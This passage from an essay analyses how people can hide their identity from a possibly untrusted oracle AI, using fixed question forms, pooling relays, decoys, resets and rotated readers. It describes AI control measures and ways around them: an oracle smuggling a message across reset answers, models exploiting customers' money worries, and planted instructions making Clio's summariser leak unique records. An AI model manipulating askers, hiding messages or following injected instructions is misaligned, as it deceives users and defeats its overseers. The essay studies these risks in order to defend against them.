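People also pick different approved terms for the same thing. *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000) cites a finding that trained indexers, who label medical articles with terms from a controlled vocabulary, were consistent only 43% of the time. If an asker always prefers one of two equivalent terms, that preference can help identify them.

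Alternatively, people can type freely and let a trusted program pick the nearest permitted question. Ely and colleagues give an example of this kind of change, in which a doctor's question about what is causing "her abdominal pain" becomes one about the possible causes of pain in the lower right abdomen in adolescent girls.

Pang, Ding and Xiao (2010), in *Embellishing Text Search Queries to Protect User Privacy*, describe an earlier system of this sort for web searches, by Murugesan and Clifton. It builds standard searches from words with related meanings and replaces whatever the user types with the standard search closest in meaning. The replacement can miss results that the original would have found. The system also handles long searches badly, because it can store only a tiny fraction of the possible word combinations. Most questions to an AI are longer than a web search, so they would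 probably lose more in the replacement.

### How much a choice can reveal

If a form allows K different questions, the answerer's chance of naming the asker can rise at most K-fold.

Suppose the pharmacy's service has 10,000 users, all equally likely to send a question. Before a question arrives, the answerer has a 0.01% chance of guessing who will send it. However it guesses, it picks one name for each of the 50 questions, so it names at most 50 users. It can be right only if the asker is one of them, which has at most a 0.5% chance.

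The proof is much the same when some people are more likely than others to be asking. Let p be the probability of the likeliest person, and let g(s) be the name that the answerer guesses when it sees question s. Then

Pr(correct) = Σ Pr(A = g(s) and S = s) ≤ Σ Pr(A = g(s)) ≤ K × p,

where A is the asker, S is the question sent, and each sum runs over the K questions.

If the answerer can link n questions to one asker, the whole series counts as a single choice among Kⁿ possibilities.

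| Linked questions | Possible series | Highest chance of naming the asker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 3 | 125,000 | 100% (no guarantee) |

A more intelligent answerer can put better names on its list, but it can't make the list longer. The proof also holds however the question was chosen. A weak program might match a message to the wrong question, and a dishonest one might try to signal who is asking through its choice, but neither can raise the answerer's chance of identifying the asker more than 50-fold. For this limit to hold against an arbitrarily strong answerer, the asker only has to trust a check that rejects every message not on the list of fixed questions, which takes a few lines of code.

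The limit depends on what the answerer already knows. If an account or internet address has narrowed the asker down to 20 people, the answerer's best guess starts at 5%, and a 50-fold rise would be more than enough to reach certainty.

The real leak is often much smaller than the limit. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) shows how to calculate the worst-case rise exactly. For each permitted question, there is a highest probability with which any one person would send it. The sum of these probabilities is the most by which the answerer's chance of guessing who asked can be multiplied. If all 10,000 users choose evenly among the 50 questions, each probability is 1/50, so the sum is 1 and the answerer learns nothing about who asked. If half the users choose evenly among 25 of the questions and the other half among the remaining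 25, the sum is 2, and the answerer's chance only doubles, to 0.02%.

In a conversation, the answerer can also influence what the asker sends next, for example by giving a vague reply that forces a follow-up. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends the calculation to such exchanges. If each choice leads to a definite message, we only need to count the different records of the conversation that the answerer could end up with under its best strategy. With K options in each of n rounds, there are at most Kⁿ such records, so the answerer can't exceed the limit by choosing its replies cleverly.

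Mestel also proves that in simple rule-based systems the leak, measured in bits, grows either in proportion to the number of rounds ("dangerous") or only with its logarithm ("safe"). A form that offers a free choice each time can be dangerous, leaking as much as 5.6 bits per question. A safe form might send the same question every day until the asker cancels it. After 100 days there would be only about 100 possible histories the answerer could have seen, so its chance of correctly identifying the asker among 10,000 users would be at most about 1%. This would suit someone who wants a daily update, but few conversations consist of one repeated question.

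### People whom the limit doesn't protect

The K-fold limit applies to an average over all the questions people might send. Suppose 49 of the 10,000 users each ask a question that nobody else asks, and the other 9,951 all ask the fiftieth question. The answerer can name all 49 with certainty, yet its overall chance of naming the right user is still only 0.5%, which is the most the limit allows.

Random noise with an ε of about 3.9 also sets a 50-fold limit, but that limit applies to each message separately. A form keeps the question much clearer, but its privacy guarantee is weaker for someone with an unusual problem.

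A single slot value can identify the person asking. Suppose a hospital gives its staff a form for engineering questions, "How should I test a [device] after replacing its [part]?", and the list of devices includes the hyperbaric chamber, a pressurised room for treating divers and some wounds. If the hospital has one chamber and one technician who looks after it, choosing that device identifies the technician. The form's designers could replace "hyperbaric chamber" with "pressure equipment", but the answer would then be less specific.

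A list of questions hides the asker best when each question is equally likely to come from any user. If each of the 50 questions were equally likely to come from any of 200 users, the answerer would have only a 0.5% chance of guessing who asked. Designing such a list requires knowing who is likely to ask what, which is sensitive information and goes out of date whenever somebody's circumstances change.

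Forms protect people's traits less well than they protect their names. Mestel shows that the same limit applies to guesses about any secret connected to the choice of question, but allowing a 50-fold rise in the chance of a correct guess is no restriction when that chance is already fairly high. Someone guessing an asker's sex starts with about a 50% chance of being right, so even a form with two questions could reveal it by doubling that chance. If the pharmacy added "can't afford the prescription" to its list of problems, everyone who chose it would reveal their money worries to the answerer.

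Evidence from web searches suggests that topics quickly reveal people's interests. In experiments in *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017), three to five revealing searches were enough for a search engine to infer that a user was probably interested in a sensitive topic. This was true of every topic tested when the user had no effective defence. Those users typed their own words. A form would prevent that, but it would still have to pass on the topic.

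### Order, timing and text boxes

The order of someone's questions also reveals information. Murugesan notes in *Privacy through deniable search* that people's successive searches share words and topics as they refine what they are looking for. Pang, Ding and Xiao give the example of a search for the symptoms of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, followed by one for its treatment. A rare value that recurs could also help the answerer link questions from different accounts.

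A program could hide the order of someone's questions by collecting them and sending them in alphabetical order. With two questions from a list of 50, this cuts the number of possible series from 2,500 to 1,275 and the highest chance of identifying the asker from 25% to about 13%. But the asker has to choose both questions before seeing either answer.

If the answerer can see the hour a question arrives, the 50 possible questions become 50 × 24 = 1,200 possible messages, and the limit after one question rises from 0.5% to 12%. *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions* (Albarqouni, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) found that activity in a Facebook group for family doctors in Australia and New Zealand peaked at nine in the morning and on Thursdays, and fell in the late afternoon and at weekends. A doctor who asks at an unusual hour is therefore one of fewer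 people who could have sent the question.

Holding every question until nine the next morning would hide what time it was asked, but some questions can't wait. One doctor in the study by Ely and colleagues wanted to know whether a pregnant woman whose waters had broken should come to the hospital right away, at 3 am, or could wait four hours.

Text boxes weaken anonymity far more than timing does. Designers often add a box for "other" or "further details" so that people don't get stuck. A box that accepts three letters allows 17,576 different entries, enough to give each of the 10,000 users a personal code. Most people wouldn't type a code, but the guarantee no longer holds, and the asker again has to rely on a sanitizer to recognise the clues in what they write. A full-sized box can also reveal the asker's spelling, tone and personal details, such as the grandmother.

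### Asking the whole list

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise people to ask an oracle AI narrow questions from a list published in advance. Outsiders can then check the questions for anything dangerous or revealing. If an asker's problem arose after the list was published, the wording can't contain clues about them, although their choice of question can still reveal something.

A short list also makes it possible to hide which question the asker chose, which is an even stronger defence. Murugesan's thesis proposes replacing each web search with a set of searches on different topics, built so that any search in the set would have produced the same set. Applied to the pharmacy's form, this might mean dividing the 50 questions into ten groups of five and always sending a whole group. The answerer could then see only ten different messages, so its chance of identifying the asker would be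 at most 0.1% after one message and 1% after two. The asker would receive four unwanted answers each time.

At the extreme, the service could send all 50 questions at once, store the answers and let people look up the one they need. The answerer would learn nothing about who wanted which answer, even over repeated visits. Because everyone would get the same answers, it couldn't tailor a reply to one frightened relative, though it could still mislead all the readers at once. A machine could also answer all 450 questions in the longer version of the form. The method fails when the list is too long to answer in full, or when people need to ask follow-up questions that aren't on it.

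### Restricting the answers instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a fixed list. This restriction is similar to a form's, but it limits what the answerer can do with knowledge about the asker rather than how much it can learn. If somebody asks which share will do best next week, the list might be the companies on a stock exchange. For more general questions, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

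Both restrictions weaken as more questions are asked. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second for the other five. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message, since two answers that are safe separately may not be safe together. Similarly, two questions that each fit hundreds of people may together fit only one person.

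Their solution is to check each partial answer, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking the next question. They also want each oracle to pursue only the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over several answers. The closest equivalent for a form is to break the link between an asker's questions, so that each counts separately.

Limiting an oracle to very short answers (a "low-bandwidth" oracle) doesn't by itself hide who is asking, because the question can still contain identifying details. The joint winners of a contest for good questions to ask such an oracle suggested having it predict crime and criticise plans, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. A detailed plan could reveal a great deal about its author, even if the oracle could reply only "good" or "bad".

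If both the questions and the answers were restricted to fixed lists, people could review every possible exchange in advance. With 50 permitted questions and ten permitted answers to each, there would be only 500 exchanges to review. A very capable AI would add little to such a system, because the reviewers would need to have thought of every answer already.

### How many real questions fit a form

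The best evidence on coverage comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades sorting doctors' questions into types. Ely and colleagues took 1,101 questions from family doctors in Iowa and 295 from primary care doctors in Oregon, and grouped those with nearly the same structure. Questions about how to treat Paget's disease and how to treat epididymitis, for example, both became "How should I treat condition x?"

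The researchers settled on 64 question types and could fully classify all but eight of the 1,396 questions. The three most common types, which were questions about the drug of choice, the cause of a symptom and the right test, covered 27% of the questions. The near-perfect coverage is less impressive because the researchers adjusted the types to fit these questions and sometimes accepted an imperfect match.

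Later research found the same concentration. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a review of 7,012 questions, reports that 34% were about drug treatment and 24% about the possible causes of a symptom or test result. According to Albarqouni and colleagues, the review also found that 30% of the question types accounted for 80% of the questions. In their own sample of 204 questions from Facebook, 14 of 42 types accounted for 81%. A few dozen forms could therefore express most of these doctors' questions.

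The slots are a problem because they multiply the number of possible questions. "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" is one type, but x could be any illness. If each of the 64 types had one slot with 1,000 possible values, the form would allow 64,000 questions, and the guarantee for 10,000 users would fail after the first question.

Broader values reduce the number of possible questions. Albarqouni and colleagues sorted their questions into 17 medical topics, such as skin, eye and ear. Combining these with their 14 most common question types gives 238 possible questions and a limit of 2.4%. But "What is the best test for an ear problem?" is too vague to be very useful, and it can still help identify the asker because only one of the 204 questions was about ears.

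Some of their question types need free text. About 11% of the questions were about what was wrong with a patient who had several findings. One was about a middle-aged woman with diabetes, osteoarthritis and long-standing skin changes who had recently developed rough, translucent bumps that didn't itch. A fixed list could include "diabetes" and "osteoarthritis", but a doctor would have to describe the bumps in detail to get a useful answer.

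Combinations of illnesses cause a similar problem. Ely and colleagues point out that reference works often explain how to treat heart failure but not how to treat it in someone who also has kidney failure. An AI's advice would be most valuable in such cases. But letting users choose two illnesses from a list of 100, instead of one, increases the number of possible choices from 100 to 4,950, which raises the limit for 10,000 users to 49.5%.

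### Who writes the forms

Even people who know a set of forms well disagree about which one fits. When 11 coders sorted the same 100 questions into the 64 types, they agreed only 55% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.53 (1 is perfect), rising to 0.62 with 26 broader categories and 0.70 with five. Two doctors with the same question might therefore choose different forms, and one doctor's habitual choices could help the answerer link that doctor's questions to each other. Having one program choose the form for everybody would reduce this signal, though its choices might still vary with how people phrase their questions.

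Later researchers have often preferred shorter lists. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?*, which covers two telemedicine services in Rio de Janeiro, uses only the 26 broader categories. *What do primary care providers want to know when caring for patients* sorts questions about frail patients into eight categories. These lists work well for counting questions, but a category like "drug treatment" has too little detail for an answerer to give a useful answer.

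Forms also reflect the work of the people who design them. Six of the seven researchers who built the 64 types were family doctors or internists, and they say that librarians or neurosurgeons might have produced a different list. In *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings*, paediatricians identified two kinds of question with no specific match among the types. One was about how to classify a disease, and the other about where to find the best and latest care for it. Breastfeeding, infant formula and intravenous feeding are also important and distinct topics for a children's doctor, according to the study, so a form with one entry for "nutrition" wouldn't be enough.

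Patients' questions may fit these forms less well than doctors' questions do. Many forms for medical questions follow PICO (patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome). For *Analysis of clinical uncertainties by health professionals and patients*, researchers looked for these four elements in questions about treating schizophrenia. They left the patients' questions out of part of the analysis, partly because they agreed so little about the elements in them and partly because there were too few questions for the statistics.

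Doctors' own questions seldom fill all four slots. *PICO as a Knowledge Representation for Clinical Questions* found only two questions in its collection that did, while 37% contained just an intervention and an outcome. It concludes that PICO suits questions about therapy better than other kinds. A form that makes every slot compulsory could therefore collect more about the asker than a free question. Adding "not stated" to each list avoids this, but slightly increases the number of possible questions.

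Some people will still have a question that no form anticipated. They can choose the nearest form, but the answer will address a slightly different problem, which could be dangerous if the difference is a drug or a dose. If they write freely instead, they lose the form's protection and reveal that they belong to the small group of people whose problems didn't fit.

They could also ask the operators to add the question to the list. If it appears the next day and somebody uses it immediately, the answerer can guess that the same person requested it. Publishing new questions in monthly batches, including some that nobody requested, would make that guess harder. The woman with the secret gambling debt might wait a month to ask how to tell her husband, but the relative in Hawick needs an answer before tomorrow's dose.

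## Pooling questions from many askers

Someone whose question fits no form can still hide it among other people's questions. This takes a relay, a trusted service between the askers and the AI, which works roughly like this:

1. It collects questions from many people over some period, such as an hour.
2. It removes each sender's account, internet address and device details.
3. It shuffles the questions, so their order no longer shows who sent theirs first.
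4. It sends them all to the AI from its own account and passes each answer back.

A pool makes different people's questions appear to come from one customer with many unrelated problems. Pools differ in how much they hide. Some hide only each person's network address and account. Others also prevent one person's questions from being linked to each other. A few merge several people's questions into one that none of them wrote.

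### Mixes, crowds and groups of k

The cryptographer David Chaum described a relay of this kind for email in 1981. His "mix" is a server that collects a batch of encrypted messages, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in a different order, so somebody watching the server can't match the messages going in with those coming out. A message can pass through several mixes with different owners, and one honest owner is enough to prevent the message from being traced to its sender.

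Crowds, a system for web browsing that Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin published in 1998, needs no central server. Each member's computer passes a request to a random member's computer, which makes a weighted random choice between passing it on again and delivering it to the website. The website's operator can tell only that someone in the crowd requested the page.

In the same year, Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity for published records. A table is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others in it. Like any anonymity set, a group of matching records hides people's identities better than it hides sensitive facts about them, since everyone in the group may have the same illness.

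### Relays for AI chat

Several services now do something similar for chatbots. DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* describes a relay to current models, including GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The relay removes the user's internet address, so every request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. An optional setting lets DuckDuckGo send the AI the user's approximate city, which improves local answers but shrinks the anonymity set to people near that city.

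Ken Liu and Erik Chi, who created the Open Anonymity Project, explain their "unlinkable inference" in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. It is meant to prevent the AI company from connecting a person's questions to each other or to the person. They also want the relay to be unable to read the questions, because otherwise it would collect everyone's secrets.

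Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineers the phone and Mac software to see how the service protects people. An outside company relays each request and sees the device's internet address but can't decrypt the contents. The device proves its right to use the service with blind-signed tokens. Apple signs these without seeing them, so it can later check that a token is valid but can't tell whose device received it.

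| Service | What it hides from the AI's operator | Who can read the question |
|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | Internet address and account | DuckDuckGo and, for most models, the AI company |
| Open Anonymity's OA Chat | Address, account and which questions share an asker | The AI company |
| Private Cloud Compute | Address and account | The machine that answers, while it works |

Dittmar and colleagues found a flaw in how Apple's system separates requests. Each one-time token contains a value that ties it to a longer-lived token for the same user and device. The machine that processes a request receives both tokens, so it could work out which requests came from the same user and device. Apple picks these machines at random, so following one person for long would require combining records from several of them.

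### The AOL searches

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number but used the same number for all of that user's searches over three months.

Within days, *New York Times* reporters had identified No. 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. According to the passage quoted in Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006), the searches that led to her included landscapers in Lilburn, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County. Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers.

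Thousands of people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn, and many more for somebody called Arnold. AOL's user number exposed Thelma Arnold because it linked both searches to one person. If AOL had given every search its own number, the reporters would have had to guess which searches came from the same person. They could still have connected her Lilburn search to one that named Gwinnett County, because Lilburn is in that county.

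Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so an answerer building a profile from her searches might have wrongly inferred that she was very sick.

### Questions that link themselves

DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* says that if users type personal information into a prompt, "no one can tell" whether they or somebody else submitted it. This claim is reasonable for a single message, since a neighbour could have asked about Thelma Arnold, but much less convincing for a series of messages or for someone whose earlier chats the AI company already has.

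Pham and colleagues tested what happens when people use an AI under their own names for months and then all switch to a relay. For each anonymous conversation, their attack finds the conversation by a known author that is closest in meaning, and matches the two only if they are close enough.

The threshold was set so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of people the company had never seen before. At that threshold, the attack correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 programmers who used coding agents, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, it did so for up to about 10%, compared with at most 1% for random guessing.

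The attack would be unreliable against general users if half of a relay's users were strangers to the company, because it would falsely match about as many strangers as it correctly matched known users. Even after the researchers removed file paths, web links and code repository names, the programmers were far more exposed, probably because they returned to the same projects.

Pham and colleagues also used standard clustering programs to group anonymous conversations by author. They scored the groups from 0 to 1, with lower scores for wrong or missing members. The programs scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups.

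Rewording the conversations before pooling them barely helped, even with a version of Open Anonymity's scrubber. The attack needs only one recognisable conversation per person, so a defence has to work on every conversation. Waiting helped more, because the attack got weaker as the named conversations got older. People are therefore safer the longer ago they gave up their named account.

The way the AI processes a question can also link it to the same user's other questions. A comment on *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for paying for AI anonymously, lists signals visible to the company's servers, such as the length of each answer and the time before its first word. The commenter argues that a simple clustering program could use these signals to group one user's requests even if the payment system keeps them perfectly separate. The comment gives no measurements for AI chat, but a relay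 that changes only the account and address would leave them all in place.

### The intersection attack

Linked questions become much more dangerous if the answerer can also learn who was using the relay each time. Suppose a relay with 500 members sends one batch a day, and each member has a 20% chance of taking part on a given day. One member keeps asking about a custody dispute over a child with epilepsy. The answerer recognises the case each time and narrows the possible askers to the members who took part on all of those days.

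An innocent member stays on the list after r such rounds with probability 0.2^r, so the expected number of innocent members still on the list is 499 × 0.2^r.

| Rounds with the question | Innocent candidates expected | Chance that only the asker is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | about 0% |
| 2 | 20.0 | about 0% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 85% |

Regular participation helps far more than a bigger pool. With 50,000 members instead of 500, the expected number of innocent candidates falls below one after seven rounds rather than four. If each of the 500 members took part 90% of the time, the attack would need 59 rounds. If everybody took part every day, it would never eliminate anyone.

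This is why some mix networks have members send dummy messages, called cover traffic, when they have no real ones to send. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) applies this idea to AI models, using a mix network with several layers of routing and cover traffic. Members then have to keep sending messages even on days when they have no questions.

The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the attacker. It assumes the answerer knows who took part, but an answerer that sees only the relay's output would need records from the relay or an internet provider, or perhaps the staff rota of a hospital that uses the service. It assumes members act independently, but nurses on the same shift tend to be online together, so more innocent candidates would remain than the table suggests. It also assumes the answerer links questions correctly. If the answerer mistakes another parent's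 custody question for part of the same case, it may rule out the real asker.

An attacker can also join the pool. If a batch holds 100 questions and the attacker sends 99 of them, the remaining question must come from the only other participant. Limiting how many questions each member can send prevents this only if the relay can stop one person from joining 99 times.

### Decoy questions

A person acting alone can partly hide their real questions by sending fake ones along with them. TrackMeNot, a 2006 browser extension by Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, sent made-up web searches in the background. In 2010, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that ordinary classifiers trained on a person's earlier searches could pick out many of the real searches from the fake ones.

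A basic weakness of decoys on random topics is that people return to their real interests. Suppose somebody sends nine decoys with every real question, drawing the decoy topics at random from a list of 1,000. If they ask about their gambling debt two weeks in a row, that topic appears both times, but on average only about 0.08 decoy topics (9 × 9/1,000) will appear in both weeks. This is another intersection attack, with topics in place of people. Keeping the same nine fake interests for years would avoid it, but the decoys would then need believable follow-up questions too.

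Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, designed decoys for AI prompts that differ from the real one only in its sensitive part. Their system works in four steps:

1. The asker's device splits a question such as "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?" into a general request and a private detail, here "Britain". It encrypts the detail so that only the AI company can read it, and suggests some alternatives.
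2. An intermediary groups requests from many users that ask for the same thing.
3. It combines the alternatives into decoys, uses a small model to discard implausible ones, and sends the AI company a shuffled mixture of real and fake questions.
4. The company answers them all and disguises the replies, so that the intermediary can pass them back without being able to read them.

The filtering in the third step makes the real questions much harder to spot. When the decoys were random combinations, classifiers trained to find the real questions scored around 80%. With filtering, they scored at most 63% or 58%, depending on the size of the filtering model. The paper calls this score F1 in one place and AUC in another. These classifiers were much weaker than a current frontier model, which might detect an unlikely combination of age, illness and job.

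The answers were almost as good as those to unprotected questions, because the real question was always in the mixture. The decoys cost money, but sharing them among users made the system up to 5.6 times cheaper than if each user had sent their own. Users still have to recognise which details are private. If someone marks the town but forgets the grandmother's unusual illness, every decoy will include that illness.

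### One question for many people

A relay can go further and replace a group's questions with a single one. Suppose 40 people ask on the same day about missed doses of warfarin. The relay could send "What should people on warfarin do after missing one, two or three doses, and how does this depend on age and other common illnesses?" Everybody would get the whole answer and find the part that applied to them.

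No single asker's style or train of thought needs to reach the answerer. The relay can protect unusual people by including a detail only if at least ten askers mentioned it, which applies k-anonymity to the question. This rule would remove both the mention of Hawick and the panic.

If questions were pooled, the answerer couldn't aim its reply at one person but could still aim it at the whole group, as with a form's shared answers. If 40 people ask how to tell their husbands about gambling debts, merging their questions hides who they are but still reveals that they are ashamed and short of money.

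Merging also requires enough people with the same question. The cost formula that Mai and colleagues derive for their shared requests gives a way to estimate this. If B questions spread evenly over T types, a batch contains about T × (1 − e^(−B/T)) different types. With 1,000 questions and 100 types, each type has about ten askers. With 10,000 types, the batch contains about 952 different types, and about 90% of people are the only asker of their type. Real questions are less evenly spread, so many people would share the common problems, but anyone with a rare one would be the only asker.

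A language model that merges the questions may also let a rare detail through. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* discusses an attack on Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising patterns in large numbers of chats. Planted instructions made the summarising model include information from unique records. Other models that checked the summaries for privacy risks rated the risk as low and missed the attack.

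An answerer with an accomplice in the pool could try the same thing by planting a question that contains an instruction for the merging model to copy out the strangest request it has received. It would be safer to have the model convert each question into entries from a fixed list, then have an ordinary program count the entries and drop the rare ones.

### Resetting the answerer

Pooling is meant to prevent the AI from linking questions from the same asker. Another option is to reset the AI after each question so that it retains nothing from earlier ones. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an oracle that answers only yes or no and returns to its original state after every answer.

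*An AI-in-a-box success model* similarly suggests often starting a new copy of the AI, straight from the trained model, to erase whatever it has learned about the questioner's psychology. The author is unsure whether this would make it much harder for the AI to write a message that persuades people in general, but expects such a message to be longer than one tailored to a particular person.

Pooling benefits the asker by preventing the answerer from combining small clues across questions. If each question narrows 10,000 hospital staff to 2,500, a copy that sees only one question can't narrow the group further. But it can still exploit whatever that question reveals. The models that steered airline customers towards a worse deal did so on the basis of a single sentence about money.

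Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined whether Ord's oracle could still smuggle out a dangerous message over many answers. He concluded that this may be possible in principle but is unclear in practice. Much depends on whether the AI can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so 1,000 answers could spell out a message of about 125 characters. The copies of the AI start out identical, so they could follow the same plan without communicating. Honesty matters here because a copy has to lie whenever the plan calls for "yes" and the truth is "no", and people may catch the lie. Each copy also has to work out which part of the message to send. A question that mentions the date or an earlier answer would help, but a sanitizer could remove those clues.

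An AI that answers in full sentences can smuggle messages into its answers more easily, because it can choose between several true ways of saying the same thing. Resetting a chatbot therefore protects less against this than resetting Ord's oracle would.

A message normally doesn't change a chatbot's model, so the chat program has to resend the earlier conversation each time. The memory is in the transcript and the company's records, and a reset has to cover those too. If the company trains its next model on old chats, some of what the reset removed could return.

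Apple's design requirements for *Private Cloud Compute* forbid the system from keeping personal data after it replies, even in logs. In 2026 Apple began running some of the system's tasks on Google's servers under the same rule. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that replies didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. They also point out that cryptography can't force a machine to delete what it has read, so Apple publishes its server programs for researchers to inspect.

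Duck.ai relies on contracts instead. The AI companies agree to delete prompts after replying, but DuckDuckGo lists exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep them where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. An answerer trying to manipulate people would have little reason to respect a contract, so a reset is most useful when someone other than the answerer controls the machine.

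### Delay, follow-ups and a relay that knows too much

Larger batches mean longer waits. The 500 members in the earlier example send about 100 questions a day. If these arrive evenly around the clock, people wait about 12 hours on average for a batch of 100 to fill, and about an hour for a batch of ten. The relative in Hawick could perhaps wait an hour. A chat service that replies in seconds can't hold questions that long, so somebody who watches the traffic entering and leaving the service may be able to use timing to match questions to their askers.

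Pooling makes follow-up questions awkward. If the answerer needs the grandmother's age, the asker has to wait for another batch to supply it. The asker also has to repeat the original question, because the answerer is reset and no longer has it, and anyone with a record of both messages can then tell that they came from the same person. An asker can avoid this by putting everything into the first message, but that message then contains more clues.

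The relay may also learn more than the answerer does. Duck.ai's servers process each message in readable form, and DuckDuckGo has a random sample sorted into about 40 topics. It says it discards the messages and stores only the topics and some general details, such as the hour and approximate country, but users can't verify this.

Encrypting questions so that the relay can't read them removes that risk, but it also prevents the relay from rewording or merging them. The asker's own device then has to do the rewording, and merging needs a more complicated arrangement. Mai and colleagues partly solve this by showing the intermediary the general request and the AI company the private details. The protection disappears if the intermediary and the company share their records. A version with several intermediaries fails only if all of them cooperate with the company.

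## Rotating the people who read the answers

The measures covered so far try to keep the AI from learning who is asking. Rotation leaves the question unchanged, so the AI can still learn about the asker, but someone else reads the answer. The people running the system pick that reader at random once the reply arrives, so an answer tailored to one person's fears will probably reach someone who doesn't share them.

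Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether to replace its ageing ventilators. The engineer who writes the question mentions being blamed for the last breakdown, and an AI with a motive of its own could exploit that. The hospital can guard against this by drawing one of its 20 engineers at random to read the answer and make the decision. This works only if the AI can't predict the draw and the engineer drawn really does decide. The draw doesn't help if the engineer who wrote the question reads the same answer afterwards and has the final say.

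### One reader, several readers or a summary

A tailored answer seldom reaches its target if the hospital picks a single reader at random. The hospital could instead give the answer to several engineers and act only if most of them agree with it, so that a manipulative answer has to persuade most of them. They would have to judge it separately, because one persuaded engineer could win over the rest.

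Another option is for one engineer to read the full answer, check its claims and pass a short summary to the decision-maker, who never sees the AI's wording. An emotional appeal then reaches the decision-maker only if it persuades the engineer and the engineer repeats it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2012 paper on oracles that if many experts examine an answer, an AI trying to influence one vulnerable person has to hide its message from all the others. That could be hard, because tailoring is often noticeable. In the airline experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model promoting a voucher over a larger refund began its advice with "Considering how tight things are right now". A second reader would probably wonder why somebody short of money should take the smaller amount.

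Software could help the checker, but not very reliably. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to spot replies that exploited a customer's situation. Given only the reply, the programs were right 79% of the time. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained programs did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data.

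### An example with 20 readers

Suppose that an answer tailored to the worried engineer misleads that engineer 30% of the time and anyone else 5% of the time. A generic answer, written to work on anybody, misleads each reader 15% of the time. If the hospital draws one of n engineers, the tailored answer succeeds with probability

0.3 × 1/n + 0.05 × (n − 1)/n.

| Possible readers | Tailored answer succeeds (%) | Generic answer succeeds (%) |
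|---|---|---|
| 1 (the asker) | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 15 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 15 |

With 20 possible readers, the tailored answer's chance of success falls from 30% to about 6%. But an answerer that accounts for the rotation would send the generic answer instead, which succeeds 15% of the time. Rotation therefore halves the risk, and a pool of three readers would reduce it as much as a pool of 20.

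Rotation can remove at most the difference between the tailored answer's success rate and the generic one's. If the generic answer worked 28% of the time, rotation would lower the risk by only two percentage points. The same limit applies to disguising style, deleting clues, pooling questions and any other method that only prevents profiling. How useful these methods are depends on how much tailoring adds to persuasion.

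Asking several people can also protect against generic answers. If the hospital acts on the majority view of three independent readers, the generic answer succeeds about 6% of the time. This assumes that the harm requires a majority. If one reckless person is enough, for example by giving the answerer a password, the chance of success rises from 15% with one reader to 39% with three and 96% with 20.

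### How much tailoring adds

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated issues such as school uniforms with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing people's agreement with its side than a human opponent without it. When neither had it, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

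For rotation, the relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without personal information. The original paper reported a significant difference, but the researchers had made a calculation error. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), personal information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so tailoring could have more than doubled the odds or made no difference.

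An older and larger experiment included something close to a rotated reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 200-word messages on four policies for 8,587 people. Some people received a generic message, some one tailored to their own traits, and others one tailored to traits they didn't have. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no persuasive message.

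| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

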